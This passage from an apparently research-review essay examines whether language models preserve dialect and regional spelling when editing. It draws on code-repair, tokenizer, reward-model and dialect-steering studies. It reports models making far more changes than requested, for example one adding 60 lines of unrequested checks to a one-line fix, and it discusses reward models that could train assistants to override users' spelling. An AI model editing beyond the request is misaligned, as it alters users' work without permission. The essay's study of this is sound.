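For most kinds of document, the study used a program to extract the content and compare it with the original. In a recipe, the program compared ingredients, quantities, steps and tips. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 would lower the score sharply, but changing it to 0.2 kilograms would have no effect. The study didn't measure damage to spelling or style, so a model could rewrite a recipe's Scots instructions in standard English and still score well, as long as the program recognised the steps.

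Laban and colleagues scored fiction with a method designed for creative writing, but they report no separate results for dialect or spelling. They also left out most tasks that changed a text's style because such changes are hard to reverse exactly.

Indirect evidence suggests that the models changed wording without changing content. The researchers tried Levenshtein distance as an alternative measure but rejected it because some documents with nearly all their content intact had low scores. The models must have changed the surface of those documents in ways the main measure ignored. The changes could have been to layout or the order of items, so they don't show that the models standardized anything. But a test of whether models preserve nonstandard language would need to count surface differences, which this study was designed to overlook.

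### A controlled test of a preservation instruction

The best-controlled test of a preservation instruction during editing comes from code repair. Zhu and colleagues took 400 short, working Python functions and planted one or two small bugs in each, for example by changing "less than" to "less than or equal to". Fixing half of the functions required changing only one token, and none required changes to more than two lines.

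The models often changed far more than the repair required. In one function, the correct repair changed a single line, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, mostly to check for problems that the function's tests did not cover. Both versions passed the tests.

The researchers tested 50 model settings, many of them pairs of the same model with and without reasoning. Under the basic prompt, the average excess edit distance (how much more a model changed than the smallest correct repair) was 0.195, or about 20 unnecessary token changes per 100 tokens. Adding "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the prompt reduced the average by one-third, to 0.131, with a decrease in all 50 settings.

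With the instruction, the share of functions that worked after repair rose from 81.5% to 83.7%, and it rose in 40 of the 50 settings. In grammatical error correction, by contrast, asking for minimal edits made models miss more errors. A bug is easier to identify than a grammatical error because it stops the function from doing what its description says, so a cautious model is less likely to leave it unfixed.

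The table shows five of the settings, all with reasoning.

| Model | Excess edit distance, basic prompt | Excess edit distance, told to keep the code | Working repairs, basic → told to keep (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.075 | 0.059 | 91.2 → 93.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.094 | 0.059 | 89.8 → 89.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.145 | 0.077 | 85.8 → 87.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.299 | 0.159 | 82.3 → 83.3 |
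| GPT-5.4 | 0.395 | 0.226 | 72.3 → 81.0 |

GPT-5.5 cut its unnecessary changes almost in half when told to keep the code, but it still made more than twice as many as Claude Opus 4.7 did without the instruction. As in van Nuenen's test of rewritten stories, the choice of model mattered more than the instruction.

The basic prompt may have encouraged some of the extra changes. It ended with "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function," and "complete" could reasonably mean adding missing safeguards. One annotator examined 100 heavily edited repairs and found that 17 were valid alternative solutions, 79 contained clearly unnecessary changes, and four were unclear.

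More specific instructions worked better. Zhu and colleagues tried several on Qwen3-14B:

| Instruction | Excess edit distance | Working repairs (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.123 | 79.0 |
| Keep as much of the original code as possible | 0.074 | 80.3 |
| Find the bug, then fix it | 0.050 | 81.3 |
| Make the smallest possible patch | 0.035 | 80.8 |
| Change no more than three lines | 0.024 | 79.3 |

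The phrase "as much as possible" leaves the amount up to the model. A three-line limit is specific, and it removed about 80% of the excess with almost no effect on the number of working repairs. This result comes from only one model, but a writer could apply the idea by asking for a specific change and stating that every other character must stay the same.

### Training a model to make smaller edits

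Zhu and colleagues also tested whether training could make a small model, Qwen3-4B, edit less without being told to. They planted bugs in 4,141 training programs and compared four methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate the smallest correct repairs.
- Rejection sampling trained it on its own working repairs that changed the least.
- Preference training showed it pairs of working repairs and taught it to favour the smaller one.
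- Reinforcement learning had it attempt repairs and gave each attempt a score.

For reinforcement learning, an attempt that failed the tests scored −0.2. A working repair scored:

> reward = 0.1 − excess edit distance

A working repair with an excess of 0.05 therefore scored 0.05, while one with an excess above 0.3 scored less than a failed attempt.

The researchers tested the trained models on the kinds of bug used in training and on 20 new kinds. They also measured general coding ability on a separate benchmark, where the original model scored 32.6%.

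| Training method | Working repairs, familiar bugs (%) | Working repairs, new bugs (%) | Excess edit distance, new bugs | Change in general coding score (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.2 | 45.8 | −0.008 | −14.9 |
| Rejection sampling | 78.2 | 78.0 | 0.107 | −6.9 |
| Preference training | 75.2 | 78.7 | 0.092 | −4.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2 | 78.2 | 0.050 | +0.6 |

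Supervised fine-tuning looked best on familiar bugs, but the fine-tuned model repaired fewer than half of the new ones. It seems to have learned to undo particular bugs rather than to edit carefully. Its tiny edit distance on new bugs is misleading because the figure covers only successful repairs.

Reinforcement learning gave the best balance. When the researchers rewarded any working repair, regardless of size, the excess edit distance was 0.189 instead of 0.050. Training a model only to get the right result therefore does little to stop it from changing other things. The model also learned to make smaller edits when fixing real bugs in Java, a language the training hadn't included. Excess edit distance on those bugs fell from 0.114 to 0.060, although the model repaired only about 7% of them before or after training.

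A developer could design a similar reward for prose that checks whether the model made the requested edit and subtracts points for each change elsewhere. The training texts would have to include dialect, since the model could otherwise learn to preserve only standard English.

### Why code may not predict dialect

The functions that Zhu and colleagues used were ordinary Python apart from the planted bugs, so a model that kept the surrounding code was keeping code much like its own. The preservation instruction had to stop models from adding to that code, while in the Scots story it would have to make them keep spellings they would normally avoid, such as "wisnae".

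Models also preserve code unusually well. In the test by Laban and colleagues, 17 of the 19 models could edit Python repeatedly with almost no loss, and Python was the only one of the 52 kinds of document for which most models managed this. They did worse on documents that were mostly natural language. Developers can train models on code by running it, which immediately exposes many unwanted changes, whereas changing "hame" to "home" in a text causes no error.

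The ranking of models can also differ between code and stories. Of the three models that both Zhu and colleagues and van Nuenen tested, GPT-5.4 made by far the most unnecessary changes to code, but it changed the style of van Nuenen's stories much less than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did. The tasks were very different, since Zhu and colleagues asked for repairs and van Nuenen asked for improvements. Even so, a model's care with code is not a good reason to choose it for editing dialect.

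### Running the same test on prose

No published study appears to have tested whether models preserve dialect or regional spelling while making an unrelated edit. The design from code repair would transfer easily and be simpler in one respect, because a name or date has an obvious correct replacement.

The tester would start with stories or letters by people who write in the variety and choose one small factual change for each. A good way to label the text is to follow Kruthof's benchmark, which separates sentences that state the edited fact, sentences that must change as a consequence, and sentences that should stay the same. *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026), a benchmark for editing office files, also counts an edit's necessary consequences as part of the edit. For dialect, the tester should label individual words, because a sentence can contain both a name to change and a spelling to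 keep. In the Scots passage, "Rab" and "Rabbie" must change and the other 21 words should stay the same.

Each model would then receive the same request with and without a preservation instruction, such as "leave every other word exactly as it is". The tester should require the model to write out the full text again in one set of runs and to replace only the target passage in another. Otherwise, a model that used a find-and-replace command would appear to be good at preserving nonstandard language, even though it never had to reproduce the protected words.

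The preservation score should cover only the protected words, and the edit should have its own score. *HyperEdit* (Zeng, Cao and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, scores only the passages that were supposed to change, because most of a document stays the same and including that text would give a high score even to a model that got the edit wrong. The table gives four possible results for the Scots passage to show why a preservation test needs both scores. In the first, the model changes the names correctly but also replaces Scots words with "wasn't", "to" and "home".

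| Result | Names correct (of 3) | Scots forms kept (of 12) | Excess edit distance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Regenerated with three standard forms | 3 | 9 | 0.125 |
| Every "Rab" replaced, giving "Tambie" | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| Only the whole word "Rab" replaced | 2 | 12 | −0.042 |
| Returned unchanged | 0 | 12 | −0.125 |

Excess edit distance alone would misrank these results. The version with "Tambie" scores zero, the same as a perfect edit, because the program changed the right number of words. The unchanged passage gets the lowest score, although it contains none of the requested changes. Zhu and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring edit distance only for repairs that passed the tests.

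A program should check that the protected words match the original exactly. Kruthof used a language model to judge whether edits had damaged protected sentences, and it counted harmless rewording as preservation. That makes sense for research papers, where the facts matter most. But in the Scots story, a judge following the same rule could accept "wasn't" in place of "wisnae" because they mean the same thing.

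The tester should also record how far each changed word is from the requested edit. A model may pay closer attention to the sentence it has to change and standardize more words there, or it may copy that sentence carefully and make more changes elsewhere. With local replacement, standardization should occur only inside the replaced passage, so a change elsewhere would mean the model issued an extra command or rewrote the file.

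The tester could measure the effect of repeated edits by asking for a different small change each time, such as a new name, then a new date, then a different breed of dog. Variety matters because Laban and colleagues found that repeating one pair of edits caused much less damage than rotating through several. On a subset of their documents, GPT-5.4 kept 87.1% of the content after 20 edits of the same kind and 66.9% after 20 varied ones. For edits this simple, a program could produce the correct version after every step, so the tester would not need to reverse any edits. Comparing the correct version with the model's would show when each Scots form disappeared and whether the model ever restored it.

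## Where the pull toward the standard comes from and how deep it goes

When a model changes "wisnae" to "wasn't", the standard form has outweighed both the original text and any instruction to keep it. Part of the reason is how developers build models. They first train a model to predict text (pretraining), then use example conversations and ratings of answers to turn it into an assistant (post-training). Either stage could favour the standard form, and so could the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens.

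### American forms in the training data

Nayeem and Rafiei found that asking for British English weakened the American default without removing it. To look for the source of that default, they counted the American and British forms on their list of matched pairs in six collections of text that developers use for pretraining. They calculated the American share of occurrences for each pair, then averaged the shares. The average for spelling ranged from 73% in Wikipedia to 87% in BookCorpus, a collection of unpublished novels. For vocabulary pairs, such as "elevator" and "lift", it ranged from 61% to 75%.

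They then searched 21 public post-training datasets and found 28.9 million occurrences, of which 76.17% were American. OpenOrca alone supplied 37% of the occurrences, so it strongly affects the total. But American forms were the majority in every dataset, ranging from 65% to 90%.

These counts are rough because they ignore context. British writers also use "program" for software, so a dataset full of programming questions will look more American than it is. The verb "lift" makes a dataset look more British than it is, because it counts as British even when an American writes it. The researchers dropped the pair "mail" and "post" from one dataset because "post" often meant an online post there.

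Even so, the other 24% amounts to nearly seven million British forms in the post-training data alone. Models have had plenty of chances to learn "colour", so a lack of examples can't explain a failure to write it. It could explain failures with the Mainz dialect, whose words rarely appear in their training data.

### How much the tokenizer contributes

Eight of the nine tokenizers that Nayeem and Rafiei tested used 3% to 5% more tokens for British spellings than for American ones. GPT-4o's, for example, uses an average of 2.77 tokens for the British spellings on the list and 2.65 for the American ones. The ninth, from the Italian model Velvet-2B, showed no significant difference. Some of the gap may reflect length, since "colour" and "travelling" each have an extra letter.

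Developers also reuse one another's tokenizers. Even the tokenizer of StableLM 2, a British model, splits every word on the list exactly as GPT-4's does.

*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) tested whether tokenizers cause models to handle dialect differently. Nine models read reasoning problems one character at a time, with each problem written in both standard American English and African American English. If the usual tokens were causing the models' lower accuracy on the dialect versions, reading by character should have narrowed the gap. The gap narrowed for four models and widened for five. But the models had learned from ordinary tokens, so the test doesn't rule out an effect during training.

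### How much more predictable the American form is

Nayeem and Rafiei next measured how strongly models expect each form. They placed the members of a pair in otherwise identical sentences, such as "The word is color" and "The word is colour", and calculated each sentence's loss:

> loss per token = −(sum of the natural logarithms of the token probabilities) ÷ number of tokens

A token that the model considers 50% likely has a loss of 0.69, and one that it considers 5% likely has a loss of 3.00. The difference between the two sentences shows which form the model finds more predictable:

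> gap = loss of the British sentence − loss of the American sentence

Splitting a word into more tokens can change its average loss, because the later pieces of a word are often easy to predict. The researchers therefore kept only pairs of sentences with the same number of tokens. This strict comparison covered only spelling and used five families of small models, with one version of each from before post-training and one from after.

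| Model family | Gap before post-training | Gap after post-training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.189 | 0.264 |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 0.210 | 0.400 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.213 | 0.234 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.226 | 0.340 |
| Falcon3 7B | 0.303 | 0.420 |

The American spelling was more predictable in every pair for all ten versions. Over a sentence of eight tokens, Llama's gap before post-training adds up to 1.51, so the American sentence is about 4.5 times as probable as the British one (*e*^1.51). After post-training, it is about 8.3 times as probable.

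That preference is modest compared with the evidence a model gets from the original when it copies a text. Suppose, for illustration, that seeing "colour" in the original multiplies the odds of "colour" over "color" by 1,000. A model that starts with odds of 4.5 to 1 in favour of "color" will then write "color" about 0.4% of the time, and one that starts at 8.3 to 1 will write it about 0.8% of the time. Either model would copy a short invitation almost perfectly, but the second would make about twice as many errors in a novel.

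The gap for African American English may be larger. Yang found an average gap of 0.56 per token across nine models before post-training. That figure isn't directly comparable, because the dialect problems differ from the standard ones in many places and Yang didn't match their token counts.

Yang also calculated how training on each problem would change a model's internal settings. The changes for a problem and its dialect version had a similarity of 0.35, where 1 would mean they pointed in the same direction. Two unrelated problems in standard English scored 0.57, and a standard problem scored 0.36 against a copy with about 15% of its characters deleted. By this measure, dialect affects a model about as much as heavy damage to the text does. But the models' internal activity still differed enough between dialect and standard English for a simple classifier to identify the version correctly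 at least 99% of the time.

### Whether post-training strengthens the default

The gap in the table grew in all five families, but this does not show that post-training on American text caused the increase. The developers used different data and methods, and Nayeem and Rafiei compared only the finished models. Post-training may also make a model more confident in general, which would widen the gap between any likely word and a less likely one. A better test would train two copies of one model on the same conversations, one with American spelling and one with British. If the gap grew only in the American copy, the spelling in the data would be the cause.

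Evidence from Arabic supports the same conclusion, but also indirectly. Robinson and colleagues concluded that post-training can bias models toward Modern Standard Arabic. Models without post-training did relatively well at writing dialect, but their answers were much less fluent.

Reward models could be one cause, because an assistant learns to produce answers that they score highly. Mire and colleagues found that 17 reward models disagreed about dialect written by people. They also tested replies to dialect, using rule-based software to convert 1,843 benchmark prompts and their answers into African American English. When the prompt was in dialect, all 17 models scored the standard answer higher than the dialect version of the same answer, with Cohen's *d* ranging from 0.34 to 0.85. Training with these scores would teach an assistant to answer dialect in standard English.

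The rule-based conversion may again account for some of this preference. In one converted answer, the assistant asks a user to "uploat" blood test results, which looks more like a typing error than dialect. Adding a similar number of misspellings to the standard answers would show how much of the penalty was specific to dialect.

Yang instead tested ten reward models by keeping the answer the same and changing only the dialect of the question. Eight of them gave significantly different scores. On average, scores were higher for algorithm problems when the question was in standard English, and higher for logic and planning problems when it was in dialect. All these effects were small (*d* ≤ 0.25). The two studies don't contradict each other, because a reward model could score answers to dialect questions fairly and still give lower scores to answers written in dialect.

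Yang also had the reward models score single words as answers to the question "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" Words found only in the dialect texts, such as "lil", scored higher than words found only in the standard texts, such as "Calculate". This is weak evidence about dialect, since "Calculate" is a strange answer in any variety of English.

Neither study included an instruction to preserve the writer's language. A tester could give a reward model the Nairobi writer's request, "fix the date, do not change my spelling", and two answers that both correct the date, one that keeps "centre" and "funnnn" and one that standardizes them. If the reward model preferred the standardized answer, training with it would reward assistants for disobeying the user.

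### Three explanations for a failure

A default can be strong and still give way completely to an instruction, so its origins don't show how deep it goes. When a model fails to keep a form, there are three broad explanations:

- **Switchable default:** the model writes the standard form unless told otherwise, and a clear instruction turns this off. A failure means that the instruction was missing or unclear.
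- **Persistent habit:** the instruction makes the nonstandard form more likely, but the pull toward the standard remains and sometimes wins.
- **Inability:** the model cannot produce the form, so no instruction can bring it out.

They make different predictions:

| What the tester measures | Switchable default | Persistent habit | Inability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention with a clear instruction | Close to 100% | Higher than without it, but incomplete | Hardly changes |
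| Drift | None while the instruction applies | Likely if the instruction loses influence | None, because the form is missing from the start |
| Reminders | Make no difference | Restore some of the forms | Make no difference |
| Examples | Help only if the instruction was unclear | Help even when the instruction was clear | Help only if they supply the missing form |

Inability is a more plausible explanation when a model standardizes new text than when it standardizes text it is copying. Even a model that doesn't know the Mainz word "Schimmes" can probably copy it from a story in the prompt. Inability is also a poor explanation when a model standardizes "centre" in the Nairobi invitation, because the correct form is already in the prompt.

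The same instruction can also produce different results in different models. In *P3B3*, Gemini 3 Flash switched almost completely to European Portuguese on request, as we would expect if its usual variety were a default that an instruction can change. Some weaker models switched only partly and then reverted, which looks more like a habit.

### Steering Arabic dialects from inside a model

Researchers can sometimes bring out a dialect without asking for it, by changing a model's internal activity as it writes. If this works, the model could already produce the dialect. Elozeiri, Abassy and colleagues (2026) tried two ways of doing this on the Arabic models ALLaM-7B and Fanar-1-9B in *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?*.

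The first method adjusted individual neurons, the small units inside a model that each output a number. The researchers looked for neurons that were often active for one or a few varieties of Arabic and much less active for the others. They then doubled the output of the target dialect's neurons in ALLaM and quadrupled it in Fanar.

The second method changed the activity of a whole layer. For most dialects, the researchers ran 12,000 pairs of sentences through each model, with the same meaning in dialect and in Modern Standard Arabic. The average difference in activity gave them a direction from the standard toward the dialect, which they added while the model wrote its first 30 tokens:

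> new activity = old activity + strength × (average for dialect − average for standard)

For comparison, they used an ordinary system prompt telling the model to write its whole answer in the dialect and avoid Modern Standard Arabic. The users' prompts were already in the dialect. The table gives results for three dialects, using Robinson and colleagues' combined score for dialect and country.

| Model and dialect | No intervention (%) | Instruction (%) | Neurons (%) | Direction (%) |
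|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ALLaM, Egyptian | 30.6 | 63.1 | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| ALLaM, Moroccan | 16.8 | 51.8 | 30.8 | 31.0 |
| ALLaM, Syrian | 9.4 | 26.0 | 6.2 | 15.6 |
| Fanar, Egyptian | 1.8 | 38.3 | 11.9 | 38.4 |
| Fanar, Moroccan | 2.5 | 34.5 | 7.0 | 41.0 |
| Fanar, Syrian | 0.6 | 15.8 | 0.7 | 4.4 |

Fanar scored only 1.8% for Egyptian Arabic by default, but it can write the dialect, since either an instruction or the added direction was enough to produce it. The direction also produced some dialect when the prompts were in Modern Standard Arabic and gave the models no dialect to copy. With these prompts, ALLaM scored 21.5% for Egyptian and 29.3% for Moroccan, and Fanar scored 5.9% and 10.2%. Neuron steering failed completely on the same prompts.

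The instruction may not have brought out all the dialect that Fanar could write. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the authenticity of Fanar's Moroccan answers at 1.07 out of 5 without any intervention, 3.00 with the instruction and 3.90 with the direction. The direction should not have done better if the instruction had fully switched off the default, so the result fits a default that persists despite the instruction. But Elozeiri and colleagues tried only one wording of the instruction and gave no examples, so a better prompt might have closed the gap.

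Native speakers agreed that the direction made Fanar's Moroccan answers more authentic, but found them less fluent and less coherent than its ordinary answers. They did not rate the answers written under the instruction, so the comparison between the direction and the instruction depends on automatic scores.

The researchers also varied how long they applied the direction. ALLaM needed it for only the first 10 to 20 tokens and then continued in dialect without it. Fanar's dialect scores kept rising as the researchers steered more of the answer, which suggests that it tended to drift back to the standard without steering, as it would if using the standard were a habit. But the answers were at most 128 tokens long, so ALLaM might also return to the standard over several pages.

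Neither model appeared to have a small group of neurons that controlled its use of the standard. Turning down the neurons associated with Modern Standard Arabic did not consistently improve results. The dialect neurons accounted on average for 15.0% of the direction separating dialect from standard in ALLaM and 7.5% in Fanar, but random groups of the same size accounted for 11.4% and 4.2%. Most of the difference between dialect and standard is therefore spread across other parts of the model. This doesn't make the default hard to override, since a plain instruction scored higher than neuron steering for every dialect in both models.

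### Training models on other varieties of English

*DiaLLM* tested whether more training could change the default itself. The researchers continued pretraining three small models on about 20 million tokens from 18 varieties of English. They then fine-tuned copies of them on answers that rule-based software had converted into Australian, Indian or Northern British English. Finally, they trained the models to favour dialect features.

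At each stage, the models answered 25 casual questions, such as what to eat after a rough day, and a program counted regional markers like "prepone", "nowt" and "I am understanding". Markers of Indian English were almost absent from the original models' answers and remained so after the extra pretraining. They rose sharply only when the researchers fine-tuned the models on answers in dialect. Pretraining on a variety was apparently not enough to make a model use it. However, the extra pretraining added little text compared with the original training data, and only about 1.6 million tokens of it were Indian.

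None of the questions asked for Indian English, so the original models may have been unable to write it or may have had no reason to. Asking them for it directly would have helped show which.

Even after the dialect training, the program found a marker in only 38% of the Indian English answers, 10% of the Northern British ones and 3% of the Australian ones. It was designed to avoid false matches, so it probably missed some markers. Other answers had dialect in unlikely places. For example, one model trained for Northern British English wrote of decisions that "align with me core values", using a casual regional pronoun in a corporate phrase.

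Human raters did notice the change for two of the three varieties. Asked whether an ordinary model's answer or a dialect-trained model's answer was more dialectal, they picked the dialect-trained one in 84% of cases for Indian English, 87% for Northern British and 48% for Australian English, excluding ties. The reported agreement between each variety's two raters is hard to reconcile with these percentages. For Indian English, 36 of the 50 judgements favoured the dialect-trained answer, so two raters judging the same 25 pairs must have agreed on at least 11 of them, or 44%, but the paper reports 28% agreement.

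Rewarding dialect features did not make the models' dialect more convincing. One form of reinforcement learning scored highest on the features it rewarded, but in Qwen3-8B it reduced a separate count of dialect markers from 2.34 to 0.87 per 1,000 tokens. A reward for preserving a writer's text, like the one for smaller code edits, would avoid this problem because it doesn't depend on a general definition of the dialect.

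### Why one prompt cannot settle the question

Most users and testers can't change the internal activity of a commercial model, so they have to work from its answers. A single retention rate is not enough, because it combines several influences. A simple model adds them up using log-odds, the scale used in logistic regression:

> log-odds of keeping a form = pull of the original text + effect of the instruction − pull of the standard

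Suppose two models each keep 90% of the nonstandard forms when told to. Without the instruction, Model A keeps 80% and Model B keeps 10%. Now suppose that the instruction loses half its effect later in a long text:

| Model | No instruction | Full effect of instruction | Half effect of instruction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model A | 80% | 90% | 86% |
| Model B | 10% | 90% | 50% |

The models look identical under the first prompt a tester tries, but Model B depends almost entirely on the instruction to keep nonstandard forms. A tester can see this difference by running the prompt without the instruction. That test doesn't explain why both models lose 10% of the forms even with the instruction. The instruction may not have clearly covered those forms, the pull toward the standard may have outweighed it, or the models may have been unable to write them.

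The tester can separate these possibilities by changing the prompt. In the Scots story, the tester would first check that the model can copy "wisnae" in a short sentence, then name "wisnae" in the prompt as a word to keep. If the model then kept the word throughout the story, the original instruction was probably unclear. If it kept "wisnae" for two pages, wrote "wasn't" on the third and went back to "wisnae" after a reminder, a persistent habit would be the better explanation. Another form in the same story might have a different explanation.
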